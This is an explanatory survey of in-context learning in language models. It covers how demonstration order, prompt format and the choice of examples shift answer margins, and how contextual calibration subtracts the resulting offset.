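# Can in-context learning separate the task from the biases of the prompt?

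## In-context learning, and what counts as signal and as bias

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to carry out a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to the model. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and the prompt is the text it starts from. The model's predictions also depend on its weights, billions of numbers that its developers fit to a large body of text during training. Fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model to a new task, adjusts those weights further using thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, found that OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, and they named this practice in-context learning.

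The answers also change with details of the prompt that are irrelevant to the task, such as which example comes last, how the lines are formatted, or which word labels a good review. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that reordering the examples alone could move GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near state of the art.

Researchers disagree about whether the task can be separated from these side effects. Some treat the side effects as a constant bias in the answer scores and subtract it. Others look inside the model for the change that the examples cause and try to extract it. Still others think the examples mostly call up a task the model already learned in training. Sceptics attribute much of the sensitivity to how researchers score answers and to weak models.

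### A prompt and its margin

Zhao and colleagues use a short sentiment prompt. The first line reads "Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative" and the second "Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive". The third line is "Input: Amazing. Sentiment:", and the model has to supply the next word. The two complete lines are demonstrations, examples that pair an input with its answer. "Amazing" is the query, the new input. "Positive" and "Negative" are the label words, which stand for the two classes. The rest (the words "Input" and "Sentiment", the colons, the line breaks) is the format, the template that holds the demonstrations and query. Each demonstration counts as one shot, so this is a two-shot prompt. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, though it may include an instruction. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 shots, as many as fit in GPT-3's context window.

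A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the end of the prompt it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results. If z₊ and z₋ are the logits of "Positive" and "Negative", and p₊ and p₋ their probabilities, the margin is

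m = z₊ − z₋ = log(p₊ / p₋)

The two expressions are equal because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, use the same quantity and call it "separation". At a margin of zero, the two words are equally likely. At +2.5 the odds are about twelve to one for "Positive", and at −0.5 about five to three for "Negative". When only the two label words are considered, the sign of the margin determines the answer.

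A model does not always answer with one of the label words. When Guo and Yuan used "right" and "left" as labels, Qwen3.5 answered with something else 45 to 74 per cent of the time in prompts with few demonstrations, and a margin between the label words does not measure this. A tokenizer may also split "toxic" into "to" and "xic", so a script that reads only the first token misjudges a correct answer.

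Even so, the margin provides more information than accuracy, which depends only on the margin's sign. A model that answers "positive" to every review scores 50 per cent on a balanced test, the same as a model that flips a coin. Guo and Yuan call the constant answer label collapse, because it no longer depends on the query. Label collapse can't be detected from accuracy alone, but it can be detected from the margins, which are almost all on one side of zero.

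### How a transformer arrives at the logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and some of the methods in dispute work on their internal parts. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and its value at a given layer and position is the hidden state there. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total, the starting vector plus the output of every layer so far, the residual stream.

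A layer has a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time, and many attention heads, which move information between positions. A head at position t computes an attention query q (unrelated to the query in the prompt) from the hidden state there. It also computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from the hidden state at each position i up to and including t. In the notation of *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), the weight on position i is the softmax of q·kᵢ/√d over these positions, where d is the dimension of the head's vectors. The head multiplies the weighted sum of the values by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at t.

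Attention heads cannot attend to later tokens. In the sentiment prompt, the hidden states of "Beautiful film" can draw on "Subpar acting", but not the other way round. If a user swaps the two lines, the hidden states in both change before the model reaches the query. Nothing in the design makes the order of the demonstrations irrelevant, so a model whose output doesn't depend on the order must have learned this in training.

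After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final hidden state into logits. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes each logit as a sum of contributions, one from every attention head, one from every feed-forward block and one from the starting vector. The margin is also such a sum. Its terms don't necessarily separate the task from the bias, because they correspond to parts of the model, and a single head's contribution can depend on the query, the demonstrations and the format all at once.

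### Signal, offset and interaction

Papers on this subject measure different things under similar names. The bookkeeping that follows comes from no single one of them and is not standard in the field; its use is to put their results on one scale. Let x be the query, D the set of demonstrations and n the nuisance factors, meaning features of the prompt that can change while the task stays the same, such as order or format. Then

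m(x, D, n) = s(x, D) + b(D, n) + g(x, D, n)

Here s is the task signal, which depends on the query and the task the demonstrations show. For a given prompt, the offset b adds the same amount to every query's margin. The interaction g is a bias whose size or direction varies with the query.

Any table of margins fits this equation, so it is informative only once its terms are defined. Here s is a query's average margin over the nuisance settings, b is the average deviation from s across queries under one setting, and g is the remainder. The open question is how large g is.

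Suppose a model sees the same demonstrations in three different orders and, for each order, answers one query whose correct label is positive and one whose correct label is negative (the numbers are invented).

| Order | Margin, positive query | Margin, negative query | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | +0.5 | one right, one wrong |
| 2 | +0.5 | −1.5 | both right |
| 3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | both wrong |

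For orders 1 and 2 alone, the signal is the average margin for each query, which is +1.5 for the positive query and −0.5 for the negative one. The margins under order 1 are 1 above the signal for both queries, and those under order 2 are 1 below, so the offsets are +1 and −1 and the interaction is zero. Subtracting each order's offset leaves margins of +1.5 and −0.5 under both orders, which makes every answer right, including the one that order 1 got wrong.

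No single offset can correct order 3. Classifying the positive query correctly requires adding more than 0.5 to its margin, while classifying the negative query correctly requires subtracting more than 0.5. The positive query has the lower margin, and an offset moves both margins by the same amount, so it cannot change their ranking.

The terms also depend on which settings are averaged. When the average includes all three orders, the signals shrink to about +0.83 and −0.17, and orders 1 and 2, which had no interaction before, now have an interaction of half a unit. The signals keep the right signs, so in this case averaging a query's margins over several orders works, while subtraction under order 3 fails.

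Averaging over orders cannot remove a bias that stays the same under every order, because that bias becomes part of s. Suppose the model always favours the word "positive" by one extra unit. Each margin in the table rises by 1, the averages over the first two orders become +2.5 and +0.5, and the model gets the negative query wrong however many such orders one adds. To detect the bias, one has to vary the label words or assume where zero should lie, for instance that margins should balance out over a balanced set of queries. Zhao and colleagues compare a biased model to a weighing scale that needs zeroing before use, and call the correction calibration. In statistics, the word also means the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, but that meaning is not intended here.

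The signal does not have to be correct either. It is the stable part of the response, so a model that misreads its demonstrations in the same way every time has a stable but wrong signal. A collapsed model may have almost no signal. If its margin is +2 for every query, subtracting the offset leaves zero for every review, and the reviews can't be told apart.

Others have split the variation in related ways. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared how far the logits moved with the template and with the question in models of at most 4 billion weights, and the template usually mattered more. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use right and wrong answers rather than margins, and divide the variance into a part due to some items being harder than others and a part due to the same item's outcome changing with the prompt. The second part combines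 offset and interaction. In orders 1 and 2 above, the positive query is right both times and the negative one only once, so their formula attributes two thirds of the variance to the prompt. But all of that share is offset, which one subtraction per order removes. A high score on such a measure therefore does not show whether the bias can be subtracted.

### Which changes count as nuisance

Separating signal from bias requires being able to tell a nuisance factor from a part of the task. Romanou and colleagues have a workable test for this. A change to the prompt preserves its meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt keeps all the information needed to reach it. Typos and stray spaces usually pass. When they checked their own changes, mostly with another language model, 99.8 per cent of cases kept all the crucial information.

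Order also counts as a bias on theoretical grounds, at least when the examples are independent. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, treat the demonstrations as evidence about which hidden task produced the prompt. The probability of the whole prompt under a candidate task is then a product with one factor for each demonstration. The product is the same in any order, so an ideal reasoner would ignore the order. Statisticians call such data exchangeable, and *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) makes the related point that a prediction which varies with the ordering is ambiguous. According to *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), real models do not in general satisfy the identities that exact reasoning of this kind would require.

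Format is a mixed case because a template can contain an instruction, which is evidence about the task but can be misleading. Tong and colleagues mention a user of Indian English who writes "revert" to mean "reply", while much of the model's training text is computer code, where the word means "undo".

Label words also carry both signal and bias. They are signal when they help the model identify the task, but a preference for one word of a pair regardless of the evidence is bias. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen demonstrations that fitted two rules equally well. In one set, every text with label 1 was a positive film review and every text with label 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the labels could stand for sentiment or for topic. Replacing 0 and 1 with words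 that named the intended feature, such as "short" and "long" for length, helped the models follow the intended rule. When that was the less usual of the two rules, the instruction-tuned version followed it 24 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 21-point gain from making half the demonstrations unambiguous.

The choice of demonstrations is the hardest to classify. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, list it with order and prompt format among the "randomness factors" that cause unwanted variation. That is reasonable for someone who draws sixteen reviews at random from a large pool and wants a stable classifier. But the demonstrations also define the task. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, take a prompt that maps Japan to Tokyo and France to Paris and has the USA as its query.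 The rule could be "capital" or "largest city", so both Washington and New York are defensible. If the examples are Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul, only "largest city" fits. A model that switches from Washington to New York between these prompts has used the information in the demonstrations, and a method that suppressed the switch would be harmful.

This is why D appears in both s and b. New demonstrations can define another task or give clearer evidence for the same one, and both effects belong in the signal. They can also shift every answer towards one label for reasons unrelated to the task, and that effect belongs in the offset. Some effects are debatable. For example, the share of positive labels among the demonstrations may be real evidence of how common positive cases are.

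A single comparison between two sets of demonstrations can't separate the effects of the examples, their order and their format. A cleaner experiment holds the set fixed while varying the order or the format, then repeats this with another set. Even this can't fully separate the factors because, as Pecher and colleagues note, an experimenter can't change the examples and keep the same order, since each order belongs to a particular set.

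### Three meanings of "separate"

The question of whether in-context learning can separate task from bias can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

One is invariance, meaning that the answers stay the same when nuisance factors change. In the notation above, b and g are never large enough to flip the sign of the margin. Users notice invariance, but it is not sufficient. A model that always answers "positive" is perfectly invariant and useless, so invariance is informative only alongside evidence that the answers follow the query.

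Another sense of separation is correctability. The answers change with the prompt, but a correction applied to the model's scores, outside the model, recovers the right ones. The correction method therefore does the separating, and it needs an estimate of the offset and a small interaction. In the table, orders 1 and 2 are correctable but not invariant, and order 3 is neither.

The most demanding claim is that the model holds the task in an internal representation free of the prompt's form. Much of this work starts from the change that demonstrations cause in the model's internal representations, which Jukić and Šnajder (2024) call the latent shift in *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision*. They write the output of an attention head as the sum of a zero-shot part, which the query would produce alone, and a part due to the demonstrations. The split is only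 approximate because it requires dropping the softmax from attention. The softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so the share that goes to the demonstrations and the share that goes to the query each depend on both.

Even an exact split between the contributions of the demonstrations and the query would not separate the task from the bias, because the demonstrations' contribution includes any effect their order has on the head. A model might also represent the task cleanly in its middle layers and still give biased answers, if later layers add a preference for one label word. Conversely, a correction to the scores can work well on a model that has no such representation.

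## How much format, order and choice of examples change the answers

Language models' answers change with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter, and the researchers who measure this disagree mostly about how much. Published figures for a harmless-looking change to the prompt range from under one percentage point of accuracy to more than seventy, partly because researchers use different statistics. Some report the spread, the gap between the best and worst prompts they tried. Others report the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a prompt's accuracy from the average. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten prompts lie about three standard deviations apart, so a standard deviation of 2 points and a spread of 6 can describe the same model. The spread also grows as researchers try more prompts, while the standard deviation on average does not.

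### Early results, 2021 to 2023

The best-known figures come from models long since replaced. Zhao and colleagues did much of their work on a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights and on SST-2, a balanced set of positive and negative film-review sentences. They drew ten sets of four demonstrations and ran each set in all 24 possible orders. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3 per cent, close to guessing, to 93.4 per cent. Adding demonstrations did not reliably help, and accuracy varied widely even with sixteen.

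They traced the variation to three biases. One is majority label bias, the model's tendency to give whichever answer is most frequent among the demonstrations. It can make one demonstration worse than none. On DBPedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, mean accuracy fell from 36.0 per cent with no demonstrations to 25.9 per cent with one, because the model often repeated the class of its only example.

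Recency bias is a tendency to favour answers near the end of the prompt. When a prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model answered "negative" nearly 90 per cent of the time, although majority label bias alone would have produced mostly positive answers. Recency bias also appeared when the model completed facts after seeing four examples. The model repeated the answers of the first two examples about 8 percentage points too often each, and those of the third and fourth 14 and 16 points too often.

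Common token bias is a model's tendency to favor words that were frequent in its training text. DBPedia has equal numbers of examples for each topic, yet GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Across all topics, the correlation between a label word's frequency on the web and how often the model chose it was 0.67.

Majority label bias and recency bias depend on the demonstrations and their order, so both can appear in the offset b. Common token bias is present in every order, so averaging over orders does not remove it. Zhao and colleagues thought the three biases together usually amount to a simple shift of the output, and calibration is based on that assumption.

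An order of examples that works well on one model may work badly on another. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested four SST-2 examples in all 24 orders on versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 0.1 to 175 billion weights. One order gave 88.7 per cent accuracy on the largest GPT-2 but 51.6 per cent on the next size down. Between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion weights, the rank correlation of the 24 orders was 0.05, so knowing which orders suited one model was almost no help with the other.

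Greater size reduced the variation in accuracy on some tasks. On SST-2, the standard deviation fell from 10.7 points in the smaller of these two GPT-3 models to 0.6 in the larger. On a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, however, the larger model's standard deviation was 7.3 points. The smaller model's was only 2.9, but its mean accuracy was 49.1 per cent, no better than guessing.

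The usual way to choose an order is to score each candidate on labelled questions, but anyone who has many labelled questions hardly needs a four-shot prompt. Lu and colleagues found a way to do without them. They let the model continue each of the 24 prompts, so that it wrote further made-up examples in the same format. They threw away the labels, which might be wrong, and pooled the texts. Each order then had to classify the whole pool. If p_v is the share of texts that receive label v under a given order, its score is the entropy

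GlobalE = −Σ p_v log p_v

An order scores zero if the model gives every text the same label, and log 2, about 0.69, if it splits the texts evenly between two labels. This version of the method, GlobalE, keeps the orders with the highest scores. A second version, LocalE, averages the entropy of the individual predictions, which penalises orders that make the model very confident about everything. Across eleven tasks, the approach raised accuracy by a relative 13 per cent. On SST-2, GlobalE raised the largest GPT-2's accuracy from 66.8 to 81.8 per cent. Orders chosen using the test answers reached 86.1 per cent.

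GlobalE works because most of the bad orders produced lopsided labels. But its score doesn't use the correct answers. In the invented table of three orders above, order 1 labels both reviews positive and scores zero, while order 2, which gets both right, and order 3, which gets both wrong, tie for the maximum. GlobalE can therefore screen out a large offset but can't detect that kind of interaction. Lu and colleagues also found that calibration raised accuracy a great deal but the variance between orders remained high, a hint that the offset was not the only cause.

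The main reference on format is *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which defines a grammar for generating prompt formats. A field consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Another string joins the fields, and lists of options also have a numbering style and a wrapper, as in (A) or [I]. Two formats count as equivalent if the same rules build them from the same descriptors, so they can differ only in capitalization, punctuation, spacing and numbering.

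Sclar and colleagues fixed the demonstrations and their order, then tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median spread was 7.5 points, and differences reached 76 points in a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. On one task, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 per cent.

FormatSpread estimates the spread in accuracy between the best and worst prompt formats without testing every format in full. The program keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy. In each round it draws one value at random from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution, so promising formats get most of the testing. Half the evaluations go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, the estimated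 spread came within 1 point of the true one, compared with 4 points when every format was tested equally often. GPT-3.5, then a current OpenAI model, had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats and a maximum of 56.

Small improvements did not lead to a good prompt format. Across two successive single changes to a format, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, the same share expected if the accuracies were randomly shuffled.

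### Format since 2025

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, tested the same kinds of format change on 52 tasks and eight newer models with 1 to 9 billion weights. They counted the most probable of the allowed answers as the model's answer. The average standard deviation over formats was about 1.5 points for Gemma 2 9B, 2 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.5 for Llama 3.2 1B, and was larger when the models wrote their answers out. If scores follow a bell curve, the earlier median spread of 7.5 points over ten formats corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4. This rough comparison gives little reason to think that small models became much less sensitive to format between 2023 and 2025.

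Changing a single character had much larger effects. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the symbol that separates demonstrations, testing thirty symbols on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.7 per cent with "&" and 52.0 with a line break. Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 64.2 to 80.2, and OpenAI's GPT-4o ranged from 33.0 with a question mark to 78.6 with "@".

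GPT-4o averaged 69.3 with a standard deviation of 8.8, so its score with the question mark was an outlier, about four standard deviations below the mean. The researchers deliberately used a naive set-up, with the demonstrations and the question in a single user message, and did not try to get the best score from any model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the same thirty symbols moved Qwen 2.5 7B's score by only 1.8 points.

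An odd separator may not be a pure nuisance factor, since it may leave unclear where one example ends and the next begins. When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt that named the separator, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on a commonsense test rose from 29.9 to 57.8 per cent. Some of the sensitivity may therefore be a reasonable response to a confusing prompt.

Rewording a prompt changes it more than altering its punctuation does, and training models to handle rewording has had limited success. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of up to 8 billion weights on many human-written templates for each task. Under every method they tried, a performance gap of 40 to 57 per cent remained between the best and the worst template. Demonstrations did not close the gap either, since with four demonstrations and no fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B averaged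 0.660 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, and 0.469 on its worst templates. Part of the difficulty seems to come from the training itself. When Sadrieh and Štefánik computed the weight updates separately for each template, the updates had conflicting signs on 57 to 64 per cent of the weights.

### Order against choice of examples

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, directly compared the effect of order with the effect of the choice of examples. They used fourteen open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights and GPT-5-nano, a small hosted model from OpenAI. For each task they drew ten sets of demonstrations and ran every set in ten orders, always on the same 500 test questions. To make orders comparable across sets, they sorted each set alphabetically (in classification tasks, first by label) and then applied the same shuffle to every set.

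Let aᵢⱼ be the accuracy with set i in order j. The two measures are

order sensitivity = average over sets i of std(aᵢ₁, …, aᵢ,₁₀)

selection sensitivity = average over orders j of std(a₁ⱼ, …, a₁₀,ⱼ)

Across all models and tasks, order sensitivity was 1.97 percentage points and selection sensitivity was 2.25. Li and colleagues conclude that order matters about as much as the choice of examples. The difference depends on the task. On average, selection sensitivity was 9 per cent higher than order sensitivity in classification, and 46 per cent higher in mathematics problems where the model writes out a solution.

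A ratio near one doesn't show that the choice of set matters as much as order, because a new set under the same shuffle also gets a new arrangement, which may or may not suit it. The two measures would be equal even if all sets were equally good on average, no shuffle were better than another across sets, and every difference came from how a particular set was arranged. Since variances add and standard deviations don't, the contribution from the choice of set is √(2.25² − 1.97²), or about 1.1 points. This rough calculation from averages suggests that order mattered more than the choice of set, unless much of both figures is noise.

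With 500 questions, a deviation of two points is ten answers, which could be noise. Every prompt is tested on the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the deviation, but individual answers may still flip with no common direction. Suppose that under a random order, question i has probability pᵢ of a right answer, independently of the other questions. The variance of the accuracy is then the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by 500. Since pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is at most 0.25, the standard deviation is at most √(0.25/500), or 2.24 points.

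The overall deviation of 1.97 points is just under that ceiling, but scattered flips alone would produce it only if 78 per cent of the questions were coin tosses. If one question in five were a coin toss and the rest were settled, the deviation would be 1.0 point, which accounts for a quarter of the variance behind a two-point deviation.

GPT-5-nano differed considerably from the average. Its order sensitivity was 2.34 points and its selection sensitivity was 1.98. The ratio of selection to order sensitivity, 0.85, was the lowest of the fifteen models, although a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights had the largest order sensitivity, at 3.6 points. The last column below shows the same calculation for each dataset.

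| Dataset | Order (points) | Selection (points) | Coin tosses needed to explain the order figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 6.1 | 4.8 | more than all questions |
| AG News | 3.8 | 3.0 | more than all questions |
| MATH | 2.2 | 1.6 | 95% |
| NYT Topics | 1.3 | 1.4 | 33% |
| MMLU | 1.1 | 1.1 | 24% |
| GSM8K | 1.0 | 0.9 | 19% |
| NYT Locations | 0.9 | 1.1 | 17% |

On DBPedia and AG News, a news-topic task, many answers must have changed together, because independent flips can't explain the result. This would happen if an order pushed the model towards or away from certain labels. On the last four datasets, independent flips could explain the whole result. Some of those flips might not come from the order, since a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt, and Li and colleagues don't report running any prompt more than once.

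*From Canonical to Complex* (2025), a study of thermodynamics questions, controls for run-to-run variation by running each of 17 prompts three times. The standard deviation between runs was 5 points, so the average of three runs has a standard error of about 3 points. The prompts' averages ranged from 36 to 54 per cent. Seventeen identical prompts would have produced a range of about 10 points by chance, so most, but not all, of the 18-point range comes from differences between the prompts.

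The order of demonstrations can affect individual prompts even when the average doesn't change. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), shuffling twelve demonstrations left the mean margin unchanged, but on half of the prompts the margin moved by more than 1, which multiplies or divides the odds by more than 2.7. The paper attributes these changes to attention heads that read late demonstrations more strongly than early ones. Other heads counteract this recency bias, and when 24 of them were disabled, the model favoured whichever label came last.

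Li and colleagues also tested whether a user can find a good order by testing many. They generated 128 orders, scored each on a development set of labelled questions and kept the best. In classification, 16 to 32 orders were enough to reach 98 per cent of the accuracy of the best order in hindsight, and the benefit levelled off at around 250 development questions. Llama 3.1 8B gained most on DBPedia, from an average of 32.6 per cent to 63.7 per cent. However, 250 labelled questions are many more than the demonstrations in the prompt, and Lu and colleagues wanted to avoid needing this extra labelled data.

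The best orders did not transfer to other datasets. Across nine models, the best order for MATH, a set of competition problems, gave 40.0 per cent on the school-level problems of GSM8K. A random order gave the same on average, while GSM8K's own best order gave 43.9. This is not very surprising, because an order in these tasks is a shuffle of an alphabetical list, and it is hard to see how "third, eighth, first" could help with different problems. On tasks that need no reasoning, order matters less as demonstrations are added, but *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found no such reduction on reasoning tasks.

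### Where the demonstrations stand in the prompt

Chat models receive a system prompt, which holds general instructions, and then the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved an unchanged block of five demonstrations between four positions: the start and end of the system prompt, and the start and end of the user's message. In the last position, the demonstrations come after the query.

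The paper tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks. On MMLU, average accuracy was 69 or 70 per cent with the demonstrations in any of the first three positions, and the differences were not statistically significant. Accuracy fell to 45 per cent when the demonstrations came after the query. The paper gives three different figures for its largest accuracy effect (6, 20 and 50 points), so these paired comparisons are a better guide.

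Attention heads can't look ahead, so when the query comes first, the model processes it without any information from the demonstrations, which plausibly explains the drop. Putting the demonstrations last is also an odd way to write a prompt, since five solved examples separate the question from its answer. The three conventional positions, which matter more for ordinary use, were about equally good on average, though the best one varied by model and task.

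### When one factor depends on another

Most of these experiments vary one factor and hold the others fixed, and the fixed choices can distort the result. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) measured the size of this distortion in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*. They tried ten orders of the demonstrations while keeping everything else fixed, including which demonstrations were used and how the data was split. They repeated this under twenty such fixed choices and averaged the deviations.

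When the other factors were frozen at a single setting, changing the order of the demonstrations gave Flan-T5, a small Google model, a deviation of 3.0 points on SST-2, more than the 2.2 points it showed when all factors varied at once. Averaged over twenty settings, the effect of order was 0.9 points. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights, averaging lowered the effect from about 1.0 to 0.5. A researcher who freezes an unlucky set of demonstrations can therefore blame the order for a problem specific to that set.

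Pecher and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not consistently sensitive to the order of examples. They use a strict criterion, counting a factor as important only if it contributes more deviation than all the other factors combined. By this criterion, order was mostly unimportant in tasks with two classes but tended to become important with more classes, which fits the large order effects on DBPedia in the newer experiment. Order also mattered more with minimal formats than with a carefully written one. Adding examples made the choice of examples less important but had no consistent effect on the importance of order. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the effect sizes may no longer hold, but the objection to holding all other factors fixed applies to newer experiments too.

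### Why steady answers are not enough

Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change. An offset towards "positive" corrects the answers for some positive reviews but makes the answers for some negative ones wrong, and these changes may cancel out on a balanced test. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) compared prompts for extracting information from medical records with Llama 3 70B. Prompts with similar accuracy differed widely in flip rate, the share of answers that changed when the wording changed.

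Flip rates can understate how sensitive a model is to the prompt when the model leans towards certain labels. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found this in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, using two older models, GPT-J (6 billion weights) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). On ten classification tasks, they reordered the demonstrations or reworded the instruction and counted how often the predicted label changed, before and after correcting for each model's leaning. The correction raised the flip rate by 99 per cent on average, and to 2.8 times the original in the most extreme case. After the correction, reworded instructions changed 43 per cent of GPT-J's answers and 50 per cent of GPT-Neo's.

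Answers that changed more with the prompt, as measured by the corrected flip rate, were more often wrong. The correlation between sensitivity and accuracy was as strong as −0.40. Chen and colleagues therefore had a model abstain on the answers that changed most, which worked better than abstaining on those with low probability.

The correction revealed so much because the model's strong lean towards one label had hidden the effect of order. Suppose a model gives every review a margin between +2 and +4, and a new order moves each margin by up to 1 in either direction. Every answer is "positive" before and after, so the flip rate is zero. Subtracting 3 from each margin puts them all between −1 and +1, where the same reordering changes many of the answers.

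## The view that the bias is an offset that can be subtracted from the answer scores

A language model can rank reviews correctly from most negative to most positive and still mislabel many of them if the cut-off between the two labels is in the wrong place. On the offset view, most prompt sensitivity in classification comes from a misplaced cut-off. If so, it can be corrected by estimating the prompt's offset and subtracting it from the answer scores, without changing the model or searching for a better prompt. Most of the research since 2021 has been about how to estimate the offset.

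### A good ranking with a misplaced cut-off

Zhao and colleagues plotted the probability that GPT-3 gave to "Positive" for 25 reviews under one sentiment prompt. The model often gave "Positive" a high probability when the review was negative, so the usual cut-off of 50 per cent produced many false positives. Moving the cut-off to 68 per cent gave an accuracy of 94 per cent on the validation set. The log-odds at 68 per cent are log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75, so moving the cut-off is the same as subtracting 0.75 from every review's log-odds and leaving the cut-off at zero.

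Subtracting an offset can only work if positive reviews mostly score higher than negative ones, whatever the general level of the scores. A standard measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive review scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An offset doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change the AUROC. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) compares the AUROC with macro-F1, which depends on the actual answers. F1 combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right, and macro-F1 averages this over the classes. On SST-2 with four demonstrations, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights typically had an average AUROC above 0.95, while its average macro-F1 hardly reached 0.8. Changing the order and balance of the demonstrations changed the macro-F1 a lot but barely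 affected the AUROC.

This is probably the best evidence for the offset view. If the margins in each class follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 allows about 88 per cent accuracy at the best cut-off, so moving the cut-off can recover much of the lost accuracy. But SST-2 is an easy task, and a stable AUROC doesn't show that the interaction is small, because two prompts can rank individual reviews quite differently and still have the same AUROC.

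Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, varied the cut-off for two models and four prompts. Accuracy ranged from near the state of the art to random guessing, depending on the cut-off. Every prompt worked well at some cut-offs, but these often didn't include 50 per cent, and they differed between prompts and between models, so a user can't rely on one cut-off for all of them.

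Some support for this view comes from work on tabular data rather than language. TabPFN is a transformer that classifies rows of a table after seeing labelled rows in its context. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) reports that TabPFN's probabilities are accurate when the labelled rows are balanced between classes but lean towards the majority class when they aren't, and that a simple change of threshold can correct this error.

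### Contextual calibration

To place the cut-off without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration. The user keeps the demonstrations and the format, and replaces the query with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". A model without bias should give each label the same probability. With the two-shot prompt about "Subpar acting" and "Beautiful film", GPT-3 scored "N/A" as 61.8 per cent positive. The user then divides the label probabilities of every real query by those of "N/A", and picks the label with the larger result. In matrix form the corrected scores are

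q = W p, with W = diag(p_N/A)⁻¹

where p holds the query's label probabilities and p_N/A those of the empty input, both rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose a review scores 55 per cent positive under this prompt. Dividing gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for "Negative". Rescaled to sum to one, these are 43 and 57 per cent, so the answer changes from positive to negative. In log-odds the division becomes a subtraction:

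log(0.55/0.45) − log(0.618/0.382) = 0.20 − 0.48 = −0.28

A margin of −0.28 corresponds to 43 per cent, as before. Contextual calibration estimates the offset as the margin of "N/A" and subtracts it from every query's margin. The estimate is right if "N/A" carries no task signal and the prompt shifts it as much as it shifts real reviews.

Calibration produced large gains on the GPT-3 models of 2021. With no demonstrations, it raised the largest model's accuracy on AG News from 43.9 to 73.9 per cent. The paper's abstract gives this 30-point gain as the maximum, although the results also include a rise from 22.0 to 59.7 per cent on DBPedia. The 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DBPedia dropped when it was given one demonstration, but calibration raised it to 61.6 per cent, well above the model's zero-shot accuracy with or without calibration. Calibration had little room to help where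 the uncorrected model was already accurate, and on SST-2 with eight demonstrations the largest model's accuracy went from 95.6 to 95.3 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the "N/A" estimate on AG News with the best possible one, which they found using the validation labels. The two gave similar accuracy, so on that dataset, at least, the empty input measured the offset about as well as labelled data could.

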